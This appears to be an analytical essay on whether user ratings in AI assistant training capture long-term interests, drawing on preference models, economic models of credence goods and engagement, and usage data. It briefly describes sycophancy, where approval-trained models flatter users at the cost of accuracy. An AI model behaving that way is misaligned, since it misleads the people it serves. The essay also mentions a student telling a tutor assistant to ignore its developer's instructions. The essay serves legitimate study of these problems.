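# Whether User Ratings of AI Assistants Already Reflect Users' Long-Term Interests

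## The worry about dependence and the replies to it

The later stages of training AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rely heavily on the opinions of people who read their answers. Critics argue that this practice rewards help that pleases people immediately and leaves them less able to work alone afterwards. Defenders reply that people already consider their own future when they judge an assistant or decide whether to keep using it.

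A student on an accounting course and a sales manager with a report due at noon might type the same request for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the sales for a single region. The assistant can give the finished formula, or it can explain how such a formula picks out rows and leave the last step to the user. The manager will almost certainly prefer the finished formula. The student may prefer it too, until she sits an exam three weeks later without the assistant.

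### How approval enters training

Approval-based training adjusts a model toward responses that people rate highly or prefer. A user rating is an explicit verdict on a response or a conversation, such as a thumbs up or a score. In a comparison, someone picks the better of two responses to the same request. That person is often a paid annotator who doesn't need the answer for their own work or study. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes the standard comparison as a rapid, local judgment with little connection to what happens when a person later uses the answer.

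People cannot judge every response that a model produces during training, so developers fit a second model to the judgments they have. This preference model takes a request and a response and returns a score, and developers tune it until the responses people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. In the most common version, the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person will choose one response over the other:

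P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for A predicts that about 88 people in 100 will choose it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how the score then serves as a reward. The assistant writes a response, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If most judges liked finished formulas, finished formulas will score well even on requests that no judge saw. Preference models are useful because they extend the judges' preferences to new requests, but they also spread anything the judges overlooked.

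User approval is one of several influences on how AI assistants are trained. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company sets rewards by considering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (a written account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Anthropic has a similar document, *Claude's Constitution*, which the company says plays a crucial role in training. It instructs the model to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Developers also generate training examples from documents of this kind, though Sharma and colleagues still give human feedback a central role.

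Written principles do not settle the matter, because user ratings partly determine how models apply them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's note on an update it withdrew in April 2025, describes thumbs up and thumbs down as a way of teaching models how to apply the principles in the Model Spec. OpenAI also concedes that training can lag behind its specification or teach behaviour that contradicts it. None of the rewards that OpenAI names measures what a user can do without the assistant.

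### The worry as an argument

Dependence is reliance on an assistant that leaves a person less able, or less willing, to do a task alone when they would want to be able to. The manager who never wishes to learn the formula is not dependent in this sense, however often she asks for it, but the student is if she needs the skill in the exam and no longer has it. The natural measure of dependence is unassisted performance, meaning how well someone does the task once they no longer have the assistant.

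This differs from feeling dependent. Sharma and colleagues grade conversations for reliance on a scale that runs from treating the assistant as one tool among many, through habitual checking and distress, to being unable to function without it. A student could score lowest on that scale, feeling no distress, and still fail the exam.

The worry then runs as follows:

1. A finished answer meets the user's need at once, and the user can see that it does.
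2. The user rates the answer then, or soon after.
3. The finished answer also takes away a chance to practise. The cost of that appears later, when the user faces a similar task alone.
4. The rating therefore omits the cost.
5. A preference model that developers fit to such ratings scores finished answers above help that leaves some of the work to the user.
6. Training moves the assistant toward finished answers, and people who wanted to learn end up less able to work alone.

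In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) compare current AI assistants with a mentor. A mentor whose student keeps coming back for solutions will eventually notice that the student is learning to rely on help, and will hold some of it back. Liu and colleagues argue that current assistants are short-sighted collaborators that answer instantly and rarely decline. They also suggest that the problem might reinforce itself, because once a task takes seconds with help, doing it alone feels slower and harder than before, which makes asking for help again more attractive. If they are right, a student may rate the finished formula more highly as her own skill declines.

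*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that conversational ratings and pairwise comparisons favour instant gratification over long-term welfare, putting at risk people's cognitive capacity, relationships, emotional well-being, and sense of agency and identity. *Position* (2026) adds that companies have a commercial motive to favour fast, low-friction exchanges, because retention goals and usage-based pricing reward them. Companies also rarely measure longer-term outcomes, and would find them hard to turn into a training signal.

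Dependence is different from sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. The two are easy to confuse, and both can come from rewarding approval. But an assistant that never flattered anybody could still produce dependence, because a student who receives a correct formula without any praise has still not learned to write one.

### Four replies

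**Raters anticipate later value.** People judge textbooks and driving lessons by what they expect to gain from them, well before any test, and they can rate an AI's response the same way. A student with an exam coming can look at a bare formula and immediately think it a poor answer for her. Her rating then includes anticipated value, the later benefit she expects from the response. She doesn't have to forecast well every time, because training draws on many judgments. If some people overestimate what they will learn while others underestimate it, the errors partly cancel.

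Errors in users' ratings cancel out only if they don't all lean the same way, and critics dispute that condition. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* cites earlier work in which people struggled to evaluate options whose effects they had not yet experienced. If most people mistake an easy session for a productive one, collecting more ratings won't correct the error. The reply is also weaker for paid annotators, who would have to imagine how a session would affect someone else later, such as in an exam.

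**Repeat users notice the effects of dependence without needing to foresee them.** The student pastes formulas for a month, does badly in a practice test and works out why. She can then start asking for explanations, mark down bare answers, complain, or move to another assistant. She can also warn her classmates, which affects the assistant's reputation among prospective users. A provider that wants her subscription next year has reason to care about these responses. Anthropic appeals to the same idea in saying it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they do us good.

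Economists would recognise this as the ordinary market discipline on an experience good, whose quality buyers discover by using it. They would ask whether help with learning is closer to a credence good, whose quality buyers cannot reliably judge even after using it. For the discipline to work, the user must notice the harm, trace it to the assistant, act on it and have a better alternative, and the provider must pass the signal on to training. Repeat use is also hard to interpret, because a student who is learning comes back and so does one who can no longer manage alone.

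**Educational buyers select for learning.** Schools, universities, parents and employers often choose a tool for someone else to learn with. They don't enjoy the convenience of the finished formula themselves, so they have no reason to overvalue it. A university can also see exam marks, compare classes and ask its teachers what they think, none of which a student can easily do. If such buyers spend enough, developers will build products for them, perhaps a version that gives students a hint first but still gives managers the formula. This would work even if every individual user were short-sighted.

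It is unclear how much difference this makes. A university may choose an assistant for its price, privacy or ease of administration, and students can still open the ordinary assistant in another tab. A special product for schools may also leave the training of the general assistant unchanged.

**Many tasks are delegated tasks.** A delegated task is one the user wants done but has no wish to learn, whereas the point of a learning task is partly or wholly to become able to do it. The sales manager only needs the formula, so her immediate rating captures the whole benefit, and an assistant that insisted on teaching her would waste her time. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to be taught how to write it, unless they have said they want to improve. Sharma and colleagues give the example of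 a navigator who has GPS and can no longer steer by the stars. They do not count the loss of this skill as disempowering unless the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

This seems to me clearly true of the manager, so critics need to show that the harm ratings omit affects tasks people care about being able to do. Borderline cases are harder. Liu and colleagues note that fractions and reading comprehension may look like things to leave to a machine, yet algebra and critical reasoning depend on them. Someone who has never learned the basic skill is badly placed to judge, even on reflection, whether she can do without it.

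### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that ratings "already reflect" long-term interests may mean any of three very different things: that ratings contain some information about those interests, that they contain enough to outweigh immediate convenience, or that the information reaches training.

Suppose the finished formula gives the student 5 points of satisfaction now but loses her 3 later, while the explanation gives her 3 now and 2 later. The explanation is better in total, by 5 points to 2. Let *w* be the weight she gives later points when she rates. She rates the finished formula at 5 − 3*w* and the explanation at 3 + 2*w*, so she rates the explanation higher only if *w* is above 0.4. At a weight of 0.2, her ratings do contain long-term information, which reduces the finished formula's lead from 2 points to 1, but training on those ratings would still favour the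 finished formula. Showing that people give some thought to the future when they rate therefore does not answer the worry.

Now suppose the student is more far-sighted, with a weight of 0.5. She rates the explanation at 4 and the finished formula at 3.5, which is the right order. The manager, who has nothing to gain later from either, rates them at 3 and 5. If half the requests come from people like each of them, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups, the finished formula averages 4.25 and the explanation 3.5. The preference model therefore learns to favor the finished formula, even for students like her. If she had mentioned her exam, the model could in principle have learned to treat her request differently.

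Information can also get lost before anyone fits a model. A student who quietly leaves gives no thumbs down, and a university's reasons for cancelling a contract may never reach anyone outside the sales department. OpenAI does consider usage patterns, along with thumbs and side-by-side preferences, when it tests a candidate model on a small share of users. Those patterns can affect which model the company releases even if return visits are not a reward in training. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) claims that existing reinforcement learning methods take only immediate preferences into account, and proposes turning signs of deskilling into a reward signal. The claim is too sweeping, given how many rewards OpenAI lists, but the paper points to a real gap.

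Developers could also use a written specification to build concern for the student's future into an assistant, even if her ratings reflected none. So showing that ratings are short-sighted would not be enough to show that assistants make people dependent.

### What would count as evidence

To test whether raters anticipate later value, researchers need to collect ratings of different kinds of help and then measure how well people perform without help. The test is whether people give higher ratings to the kind that leaves them better able to work alone. A correlation between individuals' ratings and their later scores could arise just because able students enjoy the session more.

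Such an experiment can take only an hour, but finding out whether repeat users notice the problem takes weeks, during which they can change their habits or switch assistants. Records from deployed assistants provide the scale that experiments lack, but researchers also need a separate measure of skill to distinguish satisfied learners from dependent ones among returning users. They can use economic models to work out when a provider would gain from correcting the problem, given assumptions about what users observe.

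The relevant facts about educational buyers are what they ask for before they buy, what they check afterwards, and whether they cancel when learning results are poor. For delegation, the evidence comes from usage records and surveys. A usage record shows that someone asked for a formula, and a survey can show whether they wanted to learn it, but neither shows what they will wish, five years later, that they had learned. Outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to publish to find out whether any of this information is used in training.

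## Economic models of what repeat use and reputation can correct

Suppose the provider of a paid assistant quietly switches to a cheaper model that gets one formula in ten wrong. A sales manager notices that her regional totals no longer match her invoices, and she cancels her subscription within two weeks. Defenders of user ratings rely on this kind of market discipline when they say that repeat users will notice dependence. Economists have worked out how it operates and where it stops working, which depends mostly on what buyers can observe and how soon.

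### Why a seller with repeat customers keeps quality up

In 1970 Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates his categories with clothes, a search good that people can inspect before they pay, and wine, an experience good that they can judge only after buying it.

A shop can profit from selling bad wine to a tourist who won't return, but a shop that depends on regulars loses money by doing so if their future business is worth more than what it saves. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made this argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). It requires the shop to charge more than its costs, because otherwise it loses nothing when a customer leaves.

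Suppose, as an invented example, that the provider earns $5 a month above its costs on each subscriber, who would otherwise stay for another year, and that the cheaper model would save $20 per subscriber in total. If everyone notices the errors and leaves, the provider loses $60 per subscriber to save $20. If only a quarter leave, it loses an average of $15 per subscriber and comes out ahead. It breaks even if a third leave.

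A careful minority of customers can therefore protect everyone else, as long as the seller has to offer everyone the same product. Reputation lowers the break-even point because the seller also loses potential subscribers.

### When the buyer cannot judge what she bought

Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category of credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Car repair is a standard example, because the owner knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the owner's worry remains after the bill is paid. Customers in this position have little power over sellers. According to Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, experts then have little incentive to invest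 in their own abilities.

An assistant's answer combines both kinds of good. The manager can check the formula against her invoices, so its accuracy is an experience good. The answer's effect on skill is harder to classify, because the category depends on who is using the assistant.

The accounting student will find out in her exam that she can't write the formula. But she won't learn from the exam whether she would have done better with explanations, just as a car owner can't tell from a working car whether the repair was necessary. She needs a comparison, such as a topic she studied without the assistant or a classmate who used it differently. If she has a good one, the effect on her skill is an experience good, because she can judge it after three weeks. Otherwise it is a credence good, because she can't judge it even after the exam. A trainee who has used an assistant since her first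 day at work may never have a comparison. A university that can compare whole classes is much better placed to judge the effect than either of them.

The student's discovery also comes too late to change how she prepared for the exam. A wine drinker who dislikes a bottle buys a different one next week, but the student takes the accounting course only once. The discovery can still help her in later courses, and it can help next year's students if she tells them.

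Reputation can work even when individual customers are poor judges. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, cites a field experiment on expert services in which online ratings improved outcomes, whereas letting customers diagnose their own problems did not. Erlei's own experiments treat language models as experts whose advice users can't adequately evaluate. The experiments lasted a single round, so no expert could build a reputation. Some human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. When customers could see the objectives, models whose objectives included the customer's interests outcompeted those with purely self-interested objectives, but the gains disappeared when the objectives were hidden.

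Published specifications for AI assistants might help users in a similar way. However, the experiment told customers the model's actual objective, whereas a published specification may not match the objective an assistant actually has.

Concern for reputation can also lead experts to give worse service. Erlei and Meub had clients choose repeatedly between experts whom they could recognise but whose ability they couldn't see. Skilled experts diagnosed the problem correctly 75% of the time, and could raise this to 90% by using an algorithmic aid, for a fee that they passed on to clients. They were much less likely to buy the aid than unskilled experts were. A follow-up experiment suggested that skilled experts expected clients to take the aid as a sign of low ability, and the difference disappeared when only one round was left. An assistant that holds back an answer so that a student can practise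 might have the same problem, because it could seem not to know the answer.

Competition doesn't necessarily solve this. *Asymmetric Information*, a textbook chapter, describes an insect repellent too weak for insects to notice. Buyers believe it works, and rival sellers cut their prices until none makes a profit, but the buyers are still wasting their money. Thin profit margins among AI companies would therefore not show that their customers were getting what they needed.

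An honest rival may not win customers by exposing the problem, for a reason Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). If a company sells printers cheaply and makes its money on ink, a rival could advertise the true cost of the ink, but shoppers who understood the advertisement might buy the cheap printer anyway and print less. The rival would then have paid to educate another company's customers. Similarly, a student who learns from a teaching product's advertisement that finished answers are bad for her might keep her ordinary assistant and practise more.

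The comparison with printer ink is imperfect, because an AI company doesn't profit directly from the marks a student loses. It may gain if she needs the assistant more, but that is a weaker motive than the profit from selling overpriced ink. As with ink, though, there may be nobody who profits from telling her about the loss.

### How much of the loss a user has to notice

In the earlier example, the student's single weight for later points combined how much she cares about the future with how much of it she can see. It helps to separate the two. The following numbers are illustrative.

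An answer-giving assistant is worth *g* points more to a user now than a teaching assistant, but the skill she loses by using it is worth *L* points later. She gives the future a weight of δ, and she foresees or notices a share *s* of the loss. She prefers the teaching assistant only if

*s* × δ × *L* > *g*

With *g* = 3, *L* = 8 and δ = 0.9, the whole loss is worth 7.2 points to her today, which is more than *g*, so the answer-giving assistant is a bad choice. She will see this only if *s*, the share of the loss she notices, is above 3/7.2, or about 0.42.

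Now suppose *L* is 2, as it might be for someone who seldom needs the skill. The loss is worth 1.8 points today, less than the 3 she gains, so even a user who takes the whole loss into account is right to want the answer. She would choose the teaching assistant only if she overestimated the loss by at least two-thirds, perhaps after reading alarming press coverage.

Her ratings may not reveal which situation she is in:

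| | Loss later (*L*) | Share noticed (*s*) | Lead of the answer-giving assistant in her ratings | Its true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who notices little | 8 | 0.2 | 1.56 | −4.2 |
| Manager who notices most of it | 2 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 1.2 |

Both women rate the answer-giving assistant 1.56 points higher. If these were preference model scores, the formula given earlier would predict that about 83 in 100 people choose it in either case. Only one of the women is making a mistake, and it is serious. A high rating therefore can't show whether an assistant serves its users' long-term interests unless someone also measures the loss.

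The same threshold applies to a group of raters. Suppose some notice the entire loss of 8 and the rest notice none of it. Those who notice rate the answer-giving assistant 4.2 points lower than the teaching one, and the others rate it 3 points higher. The two assistants' average ratings are equal when about 42% of raters notice. A slightly larger minority would give the teaching assistant the higher average, because those who notice have a stronger preference than those who don't.

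This advantage disappears if the developer asks people only which response they prefer. Each person then has one vote, however much is at stake, and the teaching assistant needs a majority. If the loss were 30 points instead of 8, about 11% of raters would be enough to tip the average score, but a vote would still require a majority. The thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices that developers collect are closer to votes, so they are poorly suited to detecting a large harm that few people notice.

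### What time spent and return visits reveal

So far, the user's only error has been to miss part of the loss. But she might understand the whole loss and still paste the finished formula because it is late and the answer is right there. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines this kind of inner conflict in people who use online platforms. The platform in the paper tries to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour.

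They divide the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they count only the reflective self's preferences as what she really wants. She views a series of items. With probability *p* an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she carries on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. Items are worth *v* on average to the reflective self while she remains interested, and after each one she stays interested with probability *q*. Each item also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits at all, then on average:

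items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the part with *q* covers the items she wanted and the part with *p* covers the items that she viewed on impulse afterwards. Setting *v* = 3 and *W* = 1 gives some examples:

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
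| More compulsive | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| As compulsive as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |

The middle two rows show why time spent cannot distinguish value from compulsion. She views five items in both, but the content in one is worth ten times as much to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how compulsive its content is, the version that maximises viewing is worth exactly nothing to the user, as in the last row. As the platform makes its content more compulsive, its viewing figures rise steadily until it passes that point and she suddenly quits.

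In the model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising what users want if no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable. The two can also diverge without compulsion, when people stay longer because the platform takes longer to give them what they came for. Time spent is therefore hard to interpret for a teaching assistant too. A student might spend twenty minutes on a formula because she is learning or because the explanations are bad.

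Return visits are more informative. The reflective self decides whether to come back, and it takes into account the time that the impulsive self will waste. A user who returns therefore expects the visit to be worth more than staying away. This supports the defenders' reply, but it shows only that she expects some gain, whether 10 points or 0.1. She may have been better off with a version that the platform never offered her. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at session length and the number of visitors together. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors point to compulsive content, since people with better alternatives are the first to stay away.

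They also recommend asking people how satisfied they are, or how much of their time on the platform they regret, and using the answers to check whether engagement is a good guide. User ratings are one way of asking this, so on this model a company that trains on ratings does better than one that trains on time spent.

Two of the model's assumptions limit its use for studying dependence. The first is that the reflective self accurately estimates what a visit is worth, which the student can't do if she misjudges how the assistant affects her skill. The second is that users never change. Kleinberg and colleagues keep the value of the alternative, *W*, fixed, but an assistant that erodes a skill lowers it. Suppose that working alone is worth 4 points to the student and using the assistant is worth 3, so she works alone. If a term of heavy use reduces the value of working alone to 1, she now returns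 every day, and each visit really is worth 2 points more than working alone, even though the assistant hasn't improved.

### When skill and reliance change together

Two models from 2026 allow the user's skill to change. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow someone who does many similar tasks and hands a share *r* of them to an AI. Her skill θ runs from 0 to 1, and the AI's skill *a* is fixed on the same scale. She improves by doing tasks herself and gets rusty when she delegates them. She also delegates more whenever the AI's work is better than her own. In their main version:

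rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *r*)(1 − θ) − Δ*r*θ]

rate of change of *r* = κ*r*(1 − *r*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − *a*)²]

The factors in front of the square brackets keep skill and reliance between 0 and 1. In the first bracket, practice raises skill in proportion to how much she has left to learn, and delegation lowers it at a rate set by Δ. The second bracket is her own error minus the AI's, and κ sets how quickly she reacts to the difference.

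If Δ = 2 and the student always delegates a third of her tasks, her skill settles at 0.5 wherever it starts. If she instead adjusts her reliance, and the AI's skill is also 0.5, the outcome depends on how much she delegates at first. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and delegates slightly more than a third. Her skill falls below the AI's, so the AI's work now looks better than hers. She delegates more, practises less and loses more skill, until she delegates everything and has no skill left. If she starts by delegating slightly less than a third, the same process runs in reverse, and she ends up fully skilled and using no AI.

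This is a problem for the claim that repeat users will notice the harm. The student in the model correctly notices that the AI is better than she is. She responds sensibly to each comparison, but her responses make the next comparison less favorable to her. To see the harm, she would have to compare herself with the person she would have become without the AI, and she cannot observe that person.

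Huang and Vishnoi prove that a user who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse, even with its help, than she would have without it, although her early results are reassuring. A more capable AI can considerably delay the point at which this happens, but it also causes users from a wider range of starting positions to end up with low skill.

How bad that outcome is depends on whether one measures assisted or unassisted performance. Someone who delegates everything produces work as good as the AI's, with an error of (1 − *a*)², which is 0.25 when the AI's skill *a* is 0.5 but only 0.01 when it is 0.9. With a very good AI, the manager therefore loses almost nothing as long as the AI stays available, but the student loses everything because the exam measures unassisted performance.

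Considering the future value of her skill helps a user keep it, but she can still lose it. Huang and Vishnoi represent this value as a fixed penalty on each delegated task, which affects the user's choices in the same way as making the AI less capable. If the AI's skill is 0.5, a penalty of 0.11 makes her behave as though it were 0.4. A student who starts with a skill of 0.5 can then delegate at least 43% of her tasks and still recover, up from a third. Unless the penalty is much higher, she may still fail to recover. Huang and Vishnoi suggest that, instead of the user's own foresight, the penalty could represent a training objective that rewards practice, or a rule that makes unnecessary delegation less convenient.

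Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as stylised and haven't fitted it to real behaviour, so it doesn't establish "a third" as a safe limit. The total loss of skill results partly from the main version's assumption that people learn nothing from work they delegate. When they let users learn by studying the AI's answers, the low-skill outcome remains, but users in it have some skill.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, reach a related result with a different model. Users choose how much effort to make by weighing today's output against today's effort, ignoring the effect on their skill. Effort makes a user more likely to move up to the next skill level, and she moves down at a constant rate. In the simplest version, AI help replaces effort, so users with better AI move up less often.

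Better AI can raise or maintain a user's output on every rung and still lower it overall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user produces 10 units on the bottom rung and 20 on the top, and spends half her time on each. She averages 15. Better AI raises the top figure to 21 and leaves the bottom one at 10, but she makes less effort and spends only a quarter of her time at the top. Her average falls to 12.75. Yet if she compared her output with and without the better AI on any given day, she would never find it lower with the better AI.

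Aouad and colleagues show that this happens when AI help slows skill growth by a larger proportion than it raises output, and skill also fades quickly. They consider it likely for new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, and unlikely for foundational skills, which fade little. This may be too reassuring about students, because users in the model have unlimited time and some chance of gaining skill even without effort. When skills don't fade, almost everyone in the model eventually reaches the highest skill level, but a student with one term to learn accounting might never reach it.

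They report that the paradoxes also appear when users look ahead. But a fall in output is harder to call a mistake in that case, because a far-sighted user may have decided that easier work was worth the loss.

In an extension of the model, the AI fails some of the time, and skilled users are better at spotting when it has. They make an effort where it is needed and so keep their skills, while unskilled users can't tell good output from bad and may rely on all of it. The population can then split into a skilled group and an unskilled one. If real users resemble those in the model, the people with the most to lose from dependence are also the least likely to report a problem.

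### Five conditions for correction

Neither of the 2026 models includes a company that loses customers or retrains its assistant. The reputation models do include a seller that responds, but they assume that buyers eventually learn what they bought. Taken together, the models support the five conditions sketched earlier for users' reactions to correct a long-term harm, and they allow a more exact definition of each:

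1. It is *visible* if the user, or someone choosing for her, can observe that she works less well alone.
2. It is *traced to the assistant* if they attribute this to the assistant's help and not to a hard exam or a lack of talent.
3. It is *acted on* if they respond in a way that the provider could detect, such as by giving lower ratings, asking for explanations or cancelling.
4. It is *avoidable by switching* if they can get something better at an acceptable cost, whether from another assistant or a different setting on the same one.
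5. It is *passed on to training* if the provider uses their responses to change what it rewards.

Credence goods fail the visibility or tracing condition. The student in Huang and Vishnoi's model can see how good her own work is, but she has no information showing that delegation is the cause. The impulsive user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model knows what is wrong but doesn't act on it. Hidden costs make switching harder, because no rival gains by advertising a better product. A student who meets the first four conditions can protect herself even if the provider learns nothing, but other users benefit only if the fifth condition also holds.

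The correction can fail even if each condition holds for most people. Suppose each of the five conditions holds for 80% of harmed users. If the failures are independent, all five hold for only 33% of these users, which is below the 42% needed in the earlier example. That share would be 80% if the same users failed every condition, and zero if each condition failed for a different 20%.

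## Surveys and usage records on which tasks people want done and which they want to learn

The models in the previous section concern users who lose something valuable when their skills decline. The sales manager loses little or nothing valuable when hers do. If most requests come from people like her, immediate approval is a good guide to long-term interests for most of what assistants do, and the worry about dependence applies only to the remaining requests. Usage records give a rough idea of how many of those there are. Surveys of what learners want are harder to interpret because the answers seem to depend on how researchers ask.

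### The case for handing work over

People have always handed work to specialists and tools. Most of us can't make our own shoes, and few drivers could rebuild an engine. The manager's spreadsheet likewise adds up columns that clerks used to add by hand. She is probably slower at adding on paper than they were, but it would be odd to say that this harms her.

Keeping a skill also takes time. If she spent twenty minutes a week on each of thirty skills that software could replace, that would add up to ten hours, a quarter of a normal working week. She would have to take that time from skills she does care about, such as negotiating with customers.

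If a manager asks for a formula and gets a lesson, the developer has overruled her about how to spend her morning. She could have asked for a lesson if she had wanted one. A developer who trained an assistant to hold back finished answers from everyone, for the sake of students, would make it less useful to managers.

Critics can accept nearly all of this. Delegation is harmless when people don't need the skill and know that they don't, but that doesn't settle which requests meet this condition. The comparison with specialists is also imperfect, because someone who hires an accountant is not usually taking an accounting course at the time, whereas a student can give her coursework to the same assistant that the manager uses for her report.

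### Reliance that a person would endorse on reflection

To distinguish the two women's cases, we need a standard that is stricter than what the user wants at the moment and more respectful than an outsider's view of what is good for her. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses the test mentioned earlier, which is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse the reliance. A natural reading is that we ask whether she would keep the habit if she thought calmly about its effects. The manager would, but the student, thinking of her exam, probably wouldn't.

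Anthropic's exception for people who say they want to improve also covers cases where the model can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. The student may never mention her exam, but if she pastes in an assignment sheet with marks beside each question, the model has good grounds for that inference. Anthropic also warns the model against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. It considers paternalism disrespectful and support for a person's growth a mark of real care. These principles conflict when a student asks for just a formula, and the model has to use its judgment.

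The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more weight on the user's actual choice. It compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely object when a request seems to go against the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision. The assistant should also assume, without evidence to the contrary, that people have a weak preference for self-actualisation, but this default cannot override an instruction. A student who insists on the finished formula should therefore presumably get it, perhaps with a remark about the exam.

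The answer changes if someone else has set up the assistant. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told it to tutor a ninth-grade student in maths by giving hints, not solutions. The student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve a problem about the dimensions of a garden. OpenAI wants the assistant to keep tutoring, by asking the student how to turn the description into an equation, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. An adult's earlier decision therefore overrides what the student wants in the moment.

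Both companies' approaches depend on clues in the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, her intentions or what she will do with the answer. Even a perfect standard would give the wrong result for a student whose message looks exactly like a manager's.

Sharma and colleagues instead focus on skills that a person needs to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. This test is narrower than Anthropic's in some cases. A sailor who loved navigating by the stars might bitterly regret losing the ability, even though GPS tells him where he is and he still sails where he wants to go. The accounting student could also lose her skill over the term without any harm to her beliefs or values.

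Sharma and colleagues are concerned with what happens to people in a particular situation, whether or not their abilities decline. They imagine someone who is short of time and has an AI draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. If the draft misstates his position, he has acted against his values, even though he could still have written the comment himself. He might have approved of delegating the task beforehand and discovered the problem only later.

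Reflective endorsement is the better standard for dependence as defined here, because the definition is based on whether people would want to be able to do the task alone. But the skills on Sharma and colleagues' list deserve special protection under either standard, because someone who has let an assistant judge what matters to her is poorly placed to reflect on whether she should have.

### What usage records show

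*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to analyze a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts, dating from May 2024 to June 2025. Users asked for information or advice in about 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code, in 40%, and did neither in 11%. In work-related messages, they asked it to produce something 56% of the time. A separate classification by topic found that about 10% of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching.

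Anthropic has classified Claude conversations by how the user divides the work with the model. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues classified 43% of conversations as automation, in which the user hands over the task with little involvement, and 57% as augmentation, in which the user and model work together. Learning, a category of augmentation, made up about 23% of all conversations. In Anthropic's later figures, automation led augmentation by 49% to 47% in August 2025, then trailed it by 45% to 52% that November.

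Delegation is very common, and explicit requests to learn are a sizeable minority. The gap between 10% and 23% mostly reflects different categories. The 10% figure covers a single topic, requests for tutoring, whereas Anthropic's 23% covers people seeking information or explanations on any subject, including some who will have no lasting use for the knowledge. The two companies also have different users.

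Neither set of categories captures the user's aim, which can only be guessed from the same text the assistant had. A user may ask for an explanation only to get through a meeting, or ask for a finished formula in order to study how it works. OpenAI gives the example of one user who pastes only an error message, perhaps hoping for an explanation, and another who pastes code with failed tests, hoping for a fix.

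Usage records could greatly undercount the tasks people want to learn. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the 40% of messages asking ChatGPT to produce something come from people who would, on reflection, want to be able to do the task. That would be 10% of all messages, as many as the visible requests for tutoring. If the figure were one in forty, the share would be 1%. The records are compatible with either figure. Message shares are also a poor measure of how much is at stake, because a student may do lasting damage to her exam preparation with thirty requests in a term, while a manager sends thirty harmless ones in a week.

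Asking workers directly gets closer to what they endorse. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Shao, Zope and colleagues, surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in their own occupations. Workers favoured automation for about 46% of the tasks, even after considering concerns such as losing their jobs or enjoying their work less. Their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work. This is good evidence for the delegation argument as it applies to people like the manager, but weaker evidence about beginners because, unlike beginners, people who already do a job know which parts are tedious and which taught them something.

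Usage records also show that some people regret delegating a task. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs or act against their own values. In one pattern, people asked what to say to a romantic partner, across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and received complete messages with instructions about emojis and when to press send. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later said that the words were not really theirs and that they should have trusted their own intuition.

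Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. However, users gave a thumbs up unusually often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this sort of harm. The low rate is reassuring about extreme delegation of personal judgment, but it has little bearing on the accounting student. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, which don't show whether a student asking about spreadsheets is losing a skill.

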